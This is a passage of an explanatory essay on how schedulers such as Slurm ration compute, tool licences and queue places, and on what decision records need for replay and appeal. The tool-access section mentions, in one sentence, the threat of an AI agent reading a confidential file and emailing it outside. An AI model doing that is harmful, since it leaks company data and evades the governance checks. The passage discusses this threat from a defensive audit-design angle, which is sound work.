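# Records and reasons for automated allocation of compute, tool access and queue priority

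## How automated systems ration compute, tools and places in a queue

Automated resource allocation is the use of software to decide who gets a scarce computing resource, how much they get, and when. Universities and laboratories have run shared clusters this way for decades, and AI companies now use similar methods to meter their paying customers' use. The software that decides is called an *allocator*, whether it applies a written rule or a trained model. Each time it grants, refuses, delays or ranks a request, it makes one *allocation decision*. The decision usually leaves someone worse off, even if only by a few hours, and that person may want to know why. A good explanation depends on how the allocator works.

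In 2026 such decisions affected many people who had never used a cluster, because demand for AI computing exceeded supply for much of the year. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. In late March Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began limiting how many tokens its users could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. By April GitHub, OpenAI and Windsurf had put new caps or metered billing on their coding tools, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. In December OpenAI merged the allowances for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex and corrected what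 it had called a billing mistake; TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that subscribers could now reach their limit up to "40% faster". The shortage may be easing, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in late November. But price indices for rented chips stayed fairly stable, according to the Taiwanese news report *周末鬼故事多一則？* from 聯合新聞網. That would fit badly distributed capacity better than a general glut, though the indices draw mostly on smaller cloud firms.

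### Three goods that run short in different ways

Compute is divisible, and jobs use it up over time. A cluster can give 40 nodes (individual computers) to one job and five to another, or give both jobs the same nodes at different hours. Nobody can save an idle hour for later, so it made sense for Anthropic to temporarily offer double usage in off-peak hours, which The Decoder calls an attempt to spread the load. People queue for compute as well as paying for it, although price alone could in principle ration it. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) describes Indian companies that have funding and cloud credits but still wait three to four months for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models.

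Tool access is a yes-or-no permission for an AI agent, a program in which a model acts on a user's behalf, to call a given database or piece of software. The permission can be scarce because a site has bought only ten licences, because the tool's owner sets a quota of calls, or because the operator thinks the tool is too risky to hand out widely. Waiting helps when somebody will return a licence, but not when the permission is tied to a subscription plan. In April 2026, GitHub removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan of its coding assistant, Copilot, and kept one of them, Opus 4.7, in the more expensive Pro+ plan, so Pro subscribers could not get Opus by waiting.

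Queue priority is a rank, so an allocator can't create more of it. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's score leaves the order unchanged. Moving one request up moves at least one other down, so helping one user delays another. On a half-empty machine, by contrast, an allocator can give one user more compute without taking any from the others.

The three goods also affect one another. Slurm, an open-source scheduler that runs many research clusters, tracks software licences as a resource. The *Multifactor Priority Plugin* manual page from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, explains that a site can give licences a weight in the queue. A job that asks for more licences then gets a higher rank. A site may have good reasons for this, but a request for a tool can then change who gets compute first.

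### From request to start

A request passes several tests before anything runs, and it can stall at any of them.

*Eligibility* determines whether a request can compete at all. In Slurm, a job can't start, and gains no priority for waiting, while it depends on another unfinished job or asks for more nodes or time than the cluster's current limits allow. The scheduler may therefore count very different waiting times for two users who have both waited ten days. Subscription services also restrict eligibility. In April, paused sign-ups kept all new customers out of Copilot, and on 1 June GitHub (2026) was still promising to reopen sign-ups in the coming weeks.

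A *quota* caps how much one party may use in a period. Several quotas can apply at once. Claude's paid plans have one limit that renews every five hours and another that renews every week, and Exame's *Como ver o uso do Claude e economizar tokens* (2026) notes that a subscriber with plenty left for the session can still reach the weekly limit. A provider can also change one limit without changing the other. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), the company raised the weekly limit for its coding tool by 50% from 13 May to 19 August and left the five-hour limit unchanged. Android Authority reported that OpenAI restored five-hour windows for ChatGPT Plus subscribers from 25 August, which OpenAI said would help it manage its computing resources.

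Quotas also differ in what they protect. GitHub's *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026) sets out one limit for the reliability of the whole service and another for the capacity of particular models. A user who hits the model limit can presumably switch to a different model, while hitting the reliability limit presumably means waiting. The unit of counting matters too. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, notes that OpenAI's merged allowance counts tokens rather than messages, so one long coding task can use as much of the allowance as many short questions.

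*Priority* orders the requests that remain. Most schedulers compute a *priority score* for each one and sort by it.

*Preemption* takes resources away from a job that is already running and gives them to one with a stronger claim. The displaced job may go back to the queue, and it can lose any unsaved work.

*Backfill* means starting a lower-priority job early because it fits into a gap without delaying higher-priority jobs. When the job at the head of the queue needs more nodes than are free, the free nodes would sit idle until enough others became available, so the scheduler searches further down the queue for a small, short job. Backfill depends on how long jobs will run, and for this the scheduler generally relies on the time limits that users declare when they submit them.

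A person could therefore be waiting for any of these reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy. Buying more nodes or raising a person's rank won't help if that person has used up their quota.

### Formulas, learned models and language models

Quite different kinds of software can use the same tests. Some allocators apply a written formula. A person chose its terms and weights, and anyone with the inputs can redo the sum on paper and get the same result.

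Other allocators are learned models. An engineer picks an objective, such as a short average wait, and a training process adjusts a large set of numerical parameters until the model does well on past or simulated queues. The operator can store these parameters like the weights in a formula, but most have no meaning a person could name, and typically no single parameter is the weight for waiting time. An engineer can rerun the model with the saved parameters and inputs to check whether it produces the same order, but it is much harder to determine why one job outranked another.

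A language model can also allocate resources. The operator puts the policy and the state of the queue into a prompt, and the model writes back a choice, often with an explanation. That explanation is also generated text, and experiments are needed to determine whether it gives the real cause of the choice. Many deployments also pick words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different queue order on a second run.

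Real systems can combine formulas with learned models. For example, a learned model might predict how long each job will run and pass the prediction to a formula-based scheduler. Anybody can still check the scheduler's arithmetic, but not how the model arrived at its prediction.

### Three jobs and 100 nodes

Slurm belongs with the written formulas, and SchedMD publishes both the formula and sample settings. In slightly shortened notation, a job's score is:

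> priority = site factor + (age weight × age) + (association weight × association) + (fair-share weight × fair-share) + (size weight × size) + (partition weight × partition) + (QOS weight × QOS) + (weighted sum over tracked resources) − nice value

A partition is a named group of nodes, an association ties a user to an account, and QOS (quality of service) is a class of job that the site defines. Each weighted factor runs from 0 to 1, so in the default setup a factor's weight is the most points it can contribute. The sample settings give fair-share a weight of 10,000, give age, job size and partition 1,000 each, and give QOS zero. Under these settings, the age factor reaches its maximum after 14 days.

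Take a cluster of 100 nodes with a partition factor of 1.0 throughout, and leave the remaining terms at zero. Three jobs are waiting. Job A has waited seven days, half of the 14 that count, so its age factor is 0.5 and it earns 500 points for age. It asks for 40 of the 100 nodes, which gives it a size factor of 0.4 and 400 points. The rest of the arithmetic works the same way:

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
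| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time waited | 7 days | 1.4 days | just arrived |
| Fair-share factor | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.045 |
| Nodes requested | 40 | 10 | 5, for one hour |
| Age points | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Fair-share points | 2,000 | 3,500 | 450 |
| Size points | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| Partition points | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Priority score** | **3,900** | **4,700** | **1,500** |

B leads A by 800 points. A is ahead by 400 on age and 300 on size, but B is ahead by 1,500 on fair-share. The partition term makes no difference, since all three jobs each get 1,000 points from it.

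*Fair-share* raises the priority of people who have used less than their promised share of the machine and lowers that of heavy users. With these weights, it outweighs every other factor. A difference of 0.1 in the fair-share factor is worth 1,000 points, as much as a job gains from two full weeks in the queue. A can't overtake B by waiting. Both jobs gain about 71 points a day, but A stops gaining after another week, when its age factor reaches 1.0. B would keep gaining for another 5.6 days, and its lead would grow to 1,200 points.

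A change in its fair-share factor could still help A. In the sample settings, past usage has a half-life of two weeks, so the factor should recover if A's owner runs nothing else for a while. Slurm recalculates the decay every five minutes by default, so the score of 3,900 may well be different the next day even if nobody has changed the settings.

Fair-share lets accounts that have used more than their share run jobs when the machine would otherwise be idle. SchedMD stresses that it doesn't cut anyone off at a fixed allotment. A site that wants hard limits can turn off usage decay and reset everyone's usage periodically, such as every month, but SchedMD advises keeping the decay so that the cluster doesn't end up with nothing running.

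The factor also depends on what counts as usage. By default, Slurm counts processor time. A job that takes one processor and all 64 GB of memory on a 16-processor node counts as one processor, although it leaves the other 15 nearly unusable. With the manual's example billing weights (1.0 per processor, 0.25 per gigabyte), a job with one processor and 60 GB counts as 16 units instead of 1. Its owner's fair-share then falls much faster, so their next job ranks lower in the queue.

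B's lead over A therefore depends on the weights as well as on the two jobs. If the site set the fair-share weight at 4,000 instead of 10,000, A would have 2,700 points and B 2,600, and A would come first. The order flips at a weight of about 4,667. A very low weight can also switch a factor off unintentionally, because priorities are whole numbers. In SchedMD's example, fair-share factors of 0.59534 and 0.50002 produce the same priority when the weight is only 10.

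People can also change the score directly. Any user may give a job a positive nice value, which lowers its priority; if B's owner chose 900, B would drop to 3,800 and A would lead. Only privileged users may set a negative value, which raises a job's priority. An administrator can also set the site factor or have a plugin compute it. A person who uses either value to change the order the rule would have produced is making an *override*, even though it appears as just another number in the sum.

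### What the score leaves out

A high score doesn't guarantee that Slurm looks at a job first. The scheduler takes up waiting jobs in this order:

1. jobs that can preempt others
2. jobs with an advance reservation
3. the priority tier of the partition
4. the priority score
5. the time of submission
6. the job's ID number

Slurm compares scores fourth, and only among jobs that tie on the first three tests. If A held a reservation, Slurm would evaluate it before B despite the 800-point gap. The third test, the partition's tier, is a separate setting from the partition points in the table. The tier decides which partition's jobs Slurm considers first, while the partition factor adds points to the score, so a site could give a partition the top tier and no points.

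In the example, no job can preempt another, none has a reservation, and all share a tier, so Slurm evaluates B, then A, then C. Only eight nodes are free. B needs ten, which will be free in two hours according to the running jobs' declared time limits. A needs 40 and must wait longer. C needs five nodes for one hour, so it can start now and finish an hour before B's nodes are ready. Slurm therefore starts C first, by backfill, although C's score is less than a third of B's.

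Here the deciding fact is C's time limit. Had C asked for three hours, it would still have been holding five of B's ten nodes when B was due to start, and the scheduler would have left it in the queue with the same 1,500 points. (Backfill rules can also differ in whom they protect, since a strict rule shields every higher-priority job and a looser one only the job at the head of the queue. C passes under either.)

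However, the promise not to delay B depends on a forecast based on the run times users declare, which tend to be longer than they need. Suppose the work keeping B from its last two nodes ends after 30 minutes instead of two hours. B could start then if C were not running on five of the nodes. Instead, B has to wait until the hour is up, losing half an hour even though the scheduler followed its rule correctly.

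Slurm's `sprio` command breaks each job's priority down into its components, and the `-w` option prints the weights as well. (The manual's passage on `sprio` still refers to six factors, though the same page lists nine.) A user who wonders why B is ahead of A can compare the 1,500 points B gains on fair-share with the 700 A gains on age and size.

However, `-w` prints the current weights. If an administrator changed the fair-share weight on Friday, a user who runs the command on Monday sees Monday's settings, which may not explain Thursday's order. The breakdown also leaves out the free nodes, the declared time limits and the forecast for B. While C was waiting, `sprio` would have correctly shown 450 points for fair-share, 50 for size and 1,000 for the partition, but those points were not the reason C ran first.

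## What counts as a rationale for an allocation

The points that `sprio` showed for job C were accurate and still didn't explain why C ran first, so a reason has to be more than a correct number. Someone who asks why B is ahead of A might get any of four answers:

- A *log entry* records what happened. At noon the scheduler ranked B first and A second.
- A *causal explanation* identifies what produced that order. The scheduler read a fair-share factor of 0.35 for B and 0.20 for A and multiplied both by 10,000.
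- A *justification* gives the grounds on which the policy permitted it. The site favours lighter users, and B's owner had used less, relative to their promised share, than A's owner.
- A *rationale* connects the causal explanation to the justification. It shows that the facts that produced the order are also the facts that made it permissible.

The connection matters because a decision can have a good justification that played no part in causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, but the government may have introduced it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Philosophers call a reason that favours an action, such as reducing obesity, a normative reason, and a reason on which somebody acted, such as the shareholding, a motivating reason.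 An operator could likewise cite fair-share to defend a queue order that a software bug had produced, and everything the operator said about fair-share might be true.

Some legal writing, such as *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which follows Malgieri, treats the explanation as one part of the justification. Keeping the two separate is safer for software, because an operator can write a justification without knowing what the program did.

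A good rationale is true and sufficient. It is true if the allocator actually used the rule and inputs cited in the rationale. It is sufficient if a reader who has the policy can work out from the stated facts why this outcome followed rather than the alternative.

### The decision and the policy behind it

A rule can have a different justification from the acts done under it. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, imagines a son who asks his father why J went to jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father answers that it protects the public. Judges give the first kind of reason, based on what J did, and legislators give the second, based on the law's future effects.

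A's owner can ask both why B was placed ahead of A and why fair-share weighs ten times as much as age. The site needs facts about the two jobs and their owners' past usage to answer the first question, and a defence of the weights to answer the second. It may have a good answer to one and a poor answer to the other. If the accounting system has miscounted A's usage, telling A's owner that fair-share stops heavy users from crowding out everyone else does not justify placing B first.

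A site that gives a reason for one decision commits itself to a more general rule. *The Case Against Explainability* quotes the legal scholar Schauer, who observed that people who give a reason typically provide a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. If the site puts B ahead of A because of lighter use, it should do the same for the next two jobs with the same figures, and users can hold it to that.

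### Why B before A

Why-questions usually involve a comparison. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, describes them as contrasting a fact with a foil, the alternative that did not happen. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. A *contrastive reason* cites such a cause, so it answers "why B before A" and not only "why B".

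B's partition points are no such reason, because A has the same number. Subtracting A's factors from B's and multiplying by the weights in Slurm's formula gives the rest:

| | B's factor minus A's | Weight | Points in B's favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair-share | +0.15 | 10,000 | +1,500 |
| Age | −0.40 | 1,000 | −400 |
| Size | −0.30 | 1,000 | −300 |
| Partition | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+800** |

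The contrastive reason is that B's fair-share factor was 0.15 higher, which was worth 1,500 points and outweighed A's 700-point advantage on age and size. "B has used less" would also be true, but A's owner couldn't tell from it whether A's week in the queue had added any points. The subtraction also shows that A fell 800 points short. With a fair-share factor of 0.28 instead of 0.20, A would have tied with B at 4,700 points.

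### Why "wait longer" is bad advice

A can't catch up with B by waiting, because both jobs gain priority with age at the same rate, so it wouldn't help for a helpdesk to tell A's owner to wait. A shorter age cap wouldn't help either. On the Sunbird cluster, according to training slides from SA2C, the age factor reaches its maximum after seven days. Under that setting, A would already have all its 1,000 age points and B would have 200. B would lead by only 400 points, but its lead would grow by about 143 points a day until B reached the cap too.

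A will eventually start, because B will start and leave the queue. Waiting won't move A ahead of B, but a higher fair-share factor could.

Even the figure of 0.28 describes only one moment and is no guarantee for later. Researchers have studied this problem under the name *algorithmic recourse*, which means advising people whom an algorithm has turned down on what they could change. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated applicants competing for a limited number of places, where the cut-off is the score of the last person to get in. The cut-off rose as other applicants acted on the advice they had received and new ones arrived. Under nine settings, the advice was rarely reliable over 50 rounds. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example in which candidates raise their scores to about 0.51 as advised, but one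 of them still fails, partly because a newcomer has a higher score.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, shows that the cut-off can move even when the scoring model stays the same, and suggests giving people targets that allow for the movement. In his experiments, this made the advice stay valid more often, although the targets that stayed valid most often were also harder for applicants to meet. Age creates a more basic problem in a queue, because the scheduler automatically gives A's rivals the same points without their following any advice. A site can truthfully say that 0.28 would have tied on the day, but not that it will be enough next week.

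### Five hard cases

The reason given for job C's early start should leave out its score. It is enough to say that C fitted into the free nodes and that its one-hour limit would end before the scheduler expected to start B. The reason should include "expected" because "C did not delay B" would be false if B's other nodes came free within the hour. The score would matter again if a second job had also wanted five nodes for an hour, since eight nodes can't hold both.

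Both the size and the time limit belong in the answer. "C was short" is not enough, because a one-hour job that needed 20 nodes would have stayed in the queue. Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, found a similar gap in explanations of satellite schedules. His test had ten imaging orders and three satellites, two of which couldn't reach the only ground station while the third was short of storage. In three of the seven rejections he examined, the order failed because of both problems together. An explanation program that looked only at the finished schedule named just the missing ground link, so an operator would not have learned that more storage would also have solved the problem. In two other rejections, the program named the ground link although storage was the only obstacle. Khan designed both the test and the program he criticises, and he treated his own method's answers as correct, so the result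 shows how such errors arise but doesn't measure how common they are.

A tie needs a different reason. If A's fair-share factor were 0.28, both jobs would have 4,700 points, and Slurm would put A first because its owner submitted it earlier. The full reason is "equal scores, earlier submission". If the submission times were also equal, the job ID would decide. A job ID has no bearing on who deserves to go first, but it qualifies as a rationale because the policy prescribes it and the scheduler used it. Such a rule can be defended on the grounds that something must break ties and anyone can check a number. If the tie comes only from rounding, as in SchedMD's example of a fair-share weight set too low, the reason must also mention the weight to be true.

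Wrong data are harder to deal with. Suppose the accounting system charged someone else's job to A's account. With the correct fair-share factor of 0.30, A would have had 4,900 points and beaten B by 200. The scheduler applied the right rule, but the fair-share factor it used was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which Sam orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks like one. Objectivists hold that Sam has no reason to drink it, because only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that he does, given what he could reasonably believe.

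Slurm's inputs raise a similar question, although Slurm has no beliefs. After somebody finds the mistake, it is still true that A's recorded factor was 0.20, and this explains the order, but it may well be false that A's owner had used more. The recorded figure also justifies the order if the policy requires priority to follow recorded usage. If the policy requires it to follow actual usage, B's place ahead of A has a cause but no justification, and therefore no rationale. The site should then say which figure was wrong, and that A would have come first with the right one.

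Next, suppose an administrator raises A's site factor by 900 points. A now has 4,800, the scheduler sorts the jobs correctly, and A goes first. "A had the higher score" is true but leaves out the fact that decided the matter. Without the 900 points B would lead by 800, and with them A leads by 100. A sufficient reason says that a person added the points, under what authority and on what grounds, so the override needs its own rationale. (A site plugin that gives extra points to every job of a certain kind is different, because there the points come from a general rule.)

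Rawls explains why the authority matters. He imagines an institution in which officials may secretly convict an innocent person whenever they think it would benefit society. Nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty, and everyone would wonder if they were next. The stakes in a queue are much lower, but users who know that administrators can quietly change scores have a similar reason to doubt any ranking.

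In the last case, two policies would have produced the same outcome. Slurm can also run a plain first-in, first-out queue, which would put A ahead of C, as the weighted formula does. If the site uses the formula, the reason for the order is A's lead of 2,400 points (1,550 from fair-share, 500 from age and 350 from size). "A was submitted first" is also true, but it would be the reason only if the site used the first-in, first-out policy. Identifying the reason therefore requires knowing which policy the allocator ran. Testing whether the outcome would have changed without a given reason fails here, because A would have come first under either policy.

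The difference can matter even when the order stays the same. With a fair-share weight of 5,000 instead of 10,000, B would still beat A by 50 points, but A would need a fair-share factor of only 0.21 to tie.

### Losing a fair draw

A policy can also leave the choice to chance. Say a site has ten licences for a tool. Eight applicants score above the cut-off and four are tied on it, so two licences remain for those four. Jabbari's model settles such ties at random. Each tied applicant's chance is the number of places left divided by the number tied, here one in two. Jabbari uses the draw to fill exactly the available places and makes no argument about whether it is fair.

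"You lost a fair draw" counts as a rationale because the policy required a draw and the draw determined the outcome. It doesn't give a reason for preferring the winner because there was none under the policy. The four applicants were equal on every criterion in the policy, so citing any other difference between them would be an excuse made up afterwards.

Losing a lottery can be a full reason for a refusal, but the loser also needs to know that they were in the tied group, that four people were competing for two licences, and that each had the same chance. If a scoring error put them in the draw when they should have been above the cut-off, a fair draw doesn't justify the refusal. Whether the site should draw lots or serve whoever applied first is a question about the policy. A language model's random word choice counts as a lottery in this sense only if the policy called for a draw and fixed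 the odds.

### Schedules as arguments

*Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to generate reasons about schedules automatically and proves what those reasons guarantee. The scheduling problem it covers is simpler than that of a Slurm queue. Each job has a known length and runs without interruption on one of several identical machines, and the aim is for the last machine to finish as early as possible. The paper's example is a group of nurses dividing up tasks.

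The method turns every possible assignment into a claim, such as "nurse 1 does task 2", and specifies which claims attack which. A schedule is a set of these claims. It passes if no claim in the set attacks another and if the set attacks every claim outside it. By changing the attacks, the method can test three things:

- *Feasibility.* Two claims attack each other if they give the same task to different nurses. A schedule that assigns a task twice contains an attack, and one that forgets a task leaves some claims unattacked.
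- *Efficiency.* Suppose the last nurse finishes at time L and a colleague at time S. Handing over a task of length p is an improvement if S + p < L, and the method then deletes the attack that kept this alternative out. Swapping it for a shorter task of length q is an improvement if S + p − q < L, and the method then adds an attack inside the schedule.
- *Fixed decisions.* If nurse 2 can't do a task, the claim that she does it attacks itself. If a manager insists that nurse 1 do a task, the method removes every attack on that claim.

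For instance, suppose nurse 1 has a one-hour task and a two-hour task, and nurse 2 has a one-hour task. Nurse 1 finishes after three hours and nurse 2 after one. The schedule fails the efficiency test because nurse 2 could take on nurse 1's one-hour task and still finish in under three hours (1 + 1 < 3). The method then produces a written explanation that this move would shorten the longest shift.

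Čyras and colleagues prove that a schedule fails a test if and only if an explanation of this kind exists. With n jobs and m machines, finding an explanation takes time at most proportional to n²m². Each explanation involves at most two assignments, so it is short enough to read.

However, while every optimal schedule passes this efficiency test, some worse ones do too. For example, one machine might have two three-hour jobs and another four one-hour jobs, so they finish after six and four hours. Moving a single job or swapping one job for another doesn't help, but trading one long job for two short ones would let both machines finish after five hours. The researchers accepted this limit because finding the best schedule is computationally hard in general, and they wanted explanations that a computer could produce quickly.

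The method also leaves out most of the factors that put B ahead of A. It doesn't represent priorities, waiting times or past usage, and its jobs have no owners, so it can't express fairness between users, though the paper mentions that hospital staff may ask whether a roster is fair. Someone could add attacks that represent fair-share, but would then have to prove the guarantees again. Fixed decisions have the same weakness as the administrator's 900 points, because the explanation shows that a manager insisted on them but not why.

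By the definitions above, the method provides justifications and not rationales, because it would certify the same schedule whether a solver, a nurse or a coin toss had produced it. Khan complains that argumentation and similar layers in satellite planning carry no formal guarantee of matching the optimiser. That criticism is too harsh for Čyras and colleagues, who prove that their explanations match the scheduling problem. But their proofs don't cover why a solver picked one of two equally good schedules. Khan's own method compares the total value of the two schedules, so it would find a difference of zero and miss the true reason, which would be whatever the solver used to break the tie.

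## What the decision record must contain

A *decision record* is the set of stored facts about one allocation decision. It contains enough if someone who wasn't involved can replay the decision from it and see what would have changed it. *Replay* means running the recorded inputs through the recorded policy again to check whether it produces the same decision. The record must include every fact that affected the decision, because nobody can recover those facts afterwards if they weren't stored at the time. For example, when a solver picks one of two equally good schedules, nobody can later find out why unless the tie-breaking rule was stored.

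A record can pass the replay half of this test and still be of little use. Suppose the site stores only B's score of 4,700, A's score of 3,900 and the rule that the higher score goes first. Anyone can reapply that rule and get B before A. But A's owner couldn't tell that past usage had put A behind, or that a fair-share factor of 0.28 would have produced a tie. To show this, the record must also contain the factors and weights behind the scores.

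The reader in the test is a stranger because insiders fill gaps in the record from memory. An administrator may remember what the fair-share weight was in March, but may have left by the time somebody complains. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), which proposes a design for controlling what AI agents do inside companies, separates logging from audit on similar grounds. Developers read logs while they fix a fault, whereas an auditor may arrive much later and see only part of the data.

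### The record for the three jobs

At noon the scheduler made two decisions about the jobs in the example. It ranked B above A, and it started C early. Written out in full, the records look like this:

| Field | B ranked above A | C started early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests and requesters | A: 40 nodes; B: 10 nodes; owner, account and job ID of each | C: 5 nodes for one hour; owner, account and job ID |
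| Times | Decision at noon; A eligible for 7 days, B for 1.4 days; submission times | Decision at noon; C just arrived |
| State of the resource | 100 nodes, 8 of them free | 8 nodes free; B's ten expected at 2 p.m.; declared end times of all running jobs |
| Competing requests | A, B and C | B needs 10 nodes, A needs 40 |
| Tests before the score | No preemption, no reservations, same tier | The same |
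| Factor values | A: age 0.5, fair-share 0.20, size 0.4, partition 1.0. B: age 0.1, fair-share 0.35, size 0.1, partition 1.0 | C: age 0, fair-share 0.045, size 0.05, partition 1.0 |
| Usage history | Each owner's promised share and past charges | The same for C's owner |
| Policy | Formula, weights, 14-day age cap, two-week half-life; settings version 12 | Backfill rule; settings version 12 |
| Outcome | B first with 4,700; A second with 3,900 | C starts at noon on five named nodes |
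| Rejected alternatives | A before B: 800 points short | Start B: two nodes short. Start A: 32 nodes short |
| Random seed | None; ties go by submission time, then job ID | None |
| Overrides | None | None |

A field's purpose is easiest to see when the field is missing. Without the owners, a reader can multiply A's fair-share factor by 10,000 but can't check the factor against anyone's past jobs. Without the competing requests, a reader can't tell whether B's 4,700 points were enough for first place. Without the outcome, a reader can replay the decision to produce an order but has nothing to compare it with, so a bug that had put A first would go unnoticed.

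For each request, the record needs the eligibility time, from which Slurm counts a job's age, and the submission time, which Slurm uses to break ties. It also needs the time of the decision, because the fair-share factors change as past usage decays.

The record must include the tests that ran before the score, even though they changed nothing in this case. Without them, a reader couldn't rule out that B had an advance reservation. If B had one, it would have gone first whatever its score, and it would be wrong to tell A's owner that the job had fallen 800 points short.

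A reader could replay the ranking of B above A without the number of free nodes, but needs that number to understand the decision about C, in which a job with 1,500 points started before one with 4,700. Nobody can know in advance which of the two decisions someone will question, so the scheduler has to store the number of free nodes for both.

The record should include both the forecast as it stood at noon and what happened later. If B's last two nodes came free early, a log of only the actual finishing times would make it look as though the scheduler had broken its rule by starting C. The declared end times show that it followed the rule.

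Without the usage history, replay still works, but it can't reveal whether the accounting system charged someone else's job to A's account, the mistake that would matter most to A's owner. If that happened, replaying the decision with the recorded factor of 0.20 would produce the same wrong order, and only the list of charges could reveal the error.

A missing policy version can make a correct decision look wrong. If the site later lowers the fair-share weight to 4,000, a reader who uses the current settings will find A ahead and conclude that the scheduler put the jobs in the wrong order.

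The reasons for rejecting each alternative are worth storing even when the record contains the complete formula and a complete list of competitors. A reader could otherwise work out the reasons from these, but some schedulers stop after considering a certain number of jobs. Suppose job D also requests five nodes for an hour and waits behind C. The scheduler may have considered D and found only three nodes left, or it may have stopped before reaching D. A smaller request might have helped D's owner only in the first case.

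When the policy calls for a draw, the record needs the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. If four applicants tie for two licences, there are six possible pairs of winners. Without the seed, a reader knows that each pair had the same chance but can't check that the draw produced the pair that got the licences. To rerun the draw, the reader also needs the order in which the program listed the applicants, since the same seed can produce different winners if the order changes.

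For a learned model, the saved parameters replace the weights in the record, which must also identify the code that prepared the inputs. To find out what would have changed the decision, an engineer has to rerun the model, raising A's fair-share factor slightly each time until the order reverses.

### When a person steps in

An override needs its own fields, because the score breakdown looks the same whether an administrator or a site plugin added 900 points to A's site factor. The record should give who made the change, under what authority, why, and when. It should also include the result the rule would have produced without the override.

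If the record omits the author, readers don't know whom to ask about the decision. If it omits the authority, they can't tell whether the administrator was allowed to favour A, and if it omits the reason, they can't tell whether A was urgent or its owner was the administrator's friend. An expiry date is also useful, because 900 points added for one deadline may otherwise stay in place for months.

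A person can also affect a decision by leaving it alone. Suppose A's owner appeals at 1 p.m. and the administrator reviews the ranking and lets it stand. No score changes, so a log of score changes has no entry for the appeal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that compliance requires more than logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors when people and AI systems do high-risk work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. An allocator's log should therefore include refused appeals, like any other decision.

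### A request to use a tool

The same test applies to a tool request, though the record's fields differ. For example, an AI agent summarising a company's quarterly report for an employee might ask to email the summary to someone outside the company.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Requester | The employee, who delegated to a planning agent, which delegated to a writing agent |
| Time | 2:20 p.m. |
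| Tool | Email |
| Exact arguments | The outside address, the message and the attached summary |
| Policy clause | Clause 7, version 12: no outside email in a session in which the agent has read a confidential file |
| Outcome | Refused |
| Expiry | The agent's permission to use email ends at 3 p.m.; the refusal ends with the session |

The record must name every person and agent in the chain. If it named only the writing agent, nobody could tell on whose behalf that agent had acted. In Tallam's design, an agent has only the permissions that every person and agent in the chain holds, so a missing permission may be one that the employee never had or one that the planning agent didn't pass on. A different person or program would have to fix each problem.

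The record must contain the exact arguments as well as the tool's name, because the agent could have used the same tool to email a colleague. Without the clause, a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had broken a rule or run out of time. Without the expiry time, a reader couldn't see why the same agent, making the same request at 2:50 and 3:10 on another day, got two different answers. Tallam gives every permission an end time, which a delegate may shorten but not extend.

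The record also needs more outcomes than "granted" and "refused". Tallam lists six others: pausing an action, escalating it to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the arguments, deferring the action, and rolling it back. In Tallam's example of an agent that fetches a quarterly report, the system allows the request but replaces certain personal details with tokens. The record then needs both the arguments the agent submitted and the ones the tool received.

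The record in the table fails the test even with every field filled in. Clause 7 applies only if the agent has read a confidential file, and no field shows that it did. A stranger can't replay the refusal without the session history, which in this case shows that the agent opened the quarterly report, a confidential file, at 2:05 p.m. That entry also shows what would have changed the outcome, since clause 7 would not have applied if the report had not been confidential.

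Tallam's own evidence record has the same gap. It is a tuple, a fixed list of six items:

> e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

For an action *a*, Π is the full chain of delegation, D(a) the decision, C the policy clauses that the system applied, and R each enforcement system's report on whether it carried out its part. The identifiers χ link the record to related records, and μ is a cryptographic seal. Tallam argues that the same chain, action, policy and session state will always produce the same decision. But the tuple has no field for the session state and no separate field for the action's arguments, and C holds only the clauses that applied, not the whole policy.

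An auditor could try to rebuild the session from earlier records by following χ, but Tallam also wants each record to make sense on its own, since others may be missing. The gap affects one of the attacks the architecture is meant to stop, in which an agent reads something confidential and then sends it outside.

If a tool is scarce rather than risky, its record also needs the fields used for a compute decision. For a tool with ten licences, for example, these include how many were in use, who held them and until when, and who else was waiting.

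### Three published formats

Macrocosmos, a company that rents computing power for runs on its IOTA platform, publishes records that come closer to meeting the test for compute. Its *Auditor Payout System* documents a public service where anyone can look up which machine the company chose for a run, which machines it rejected, and why. Slurm does the reverse, choosing a job for its machines, but the questions about each choice are much the same.

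The company ranks machines by a score, and the lowest score wins:

> score = price per runner × (memory offered ÷ memory required) × 1/√(number of accelerators)

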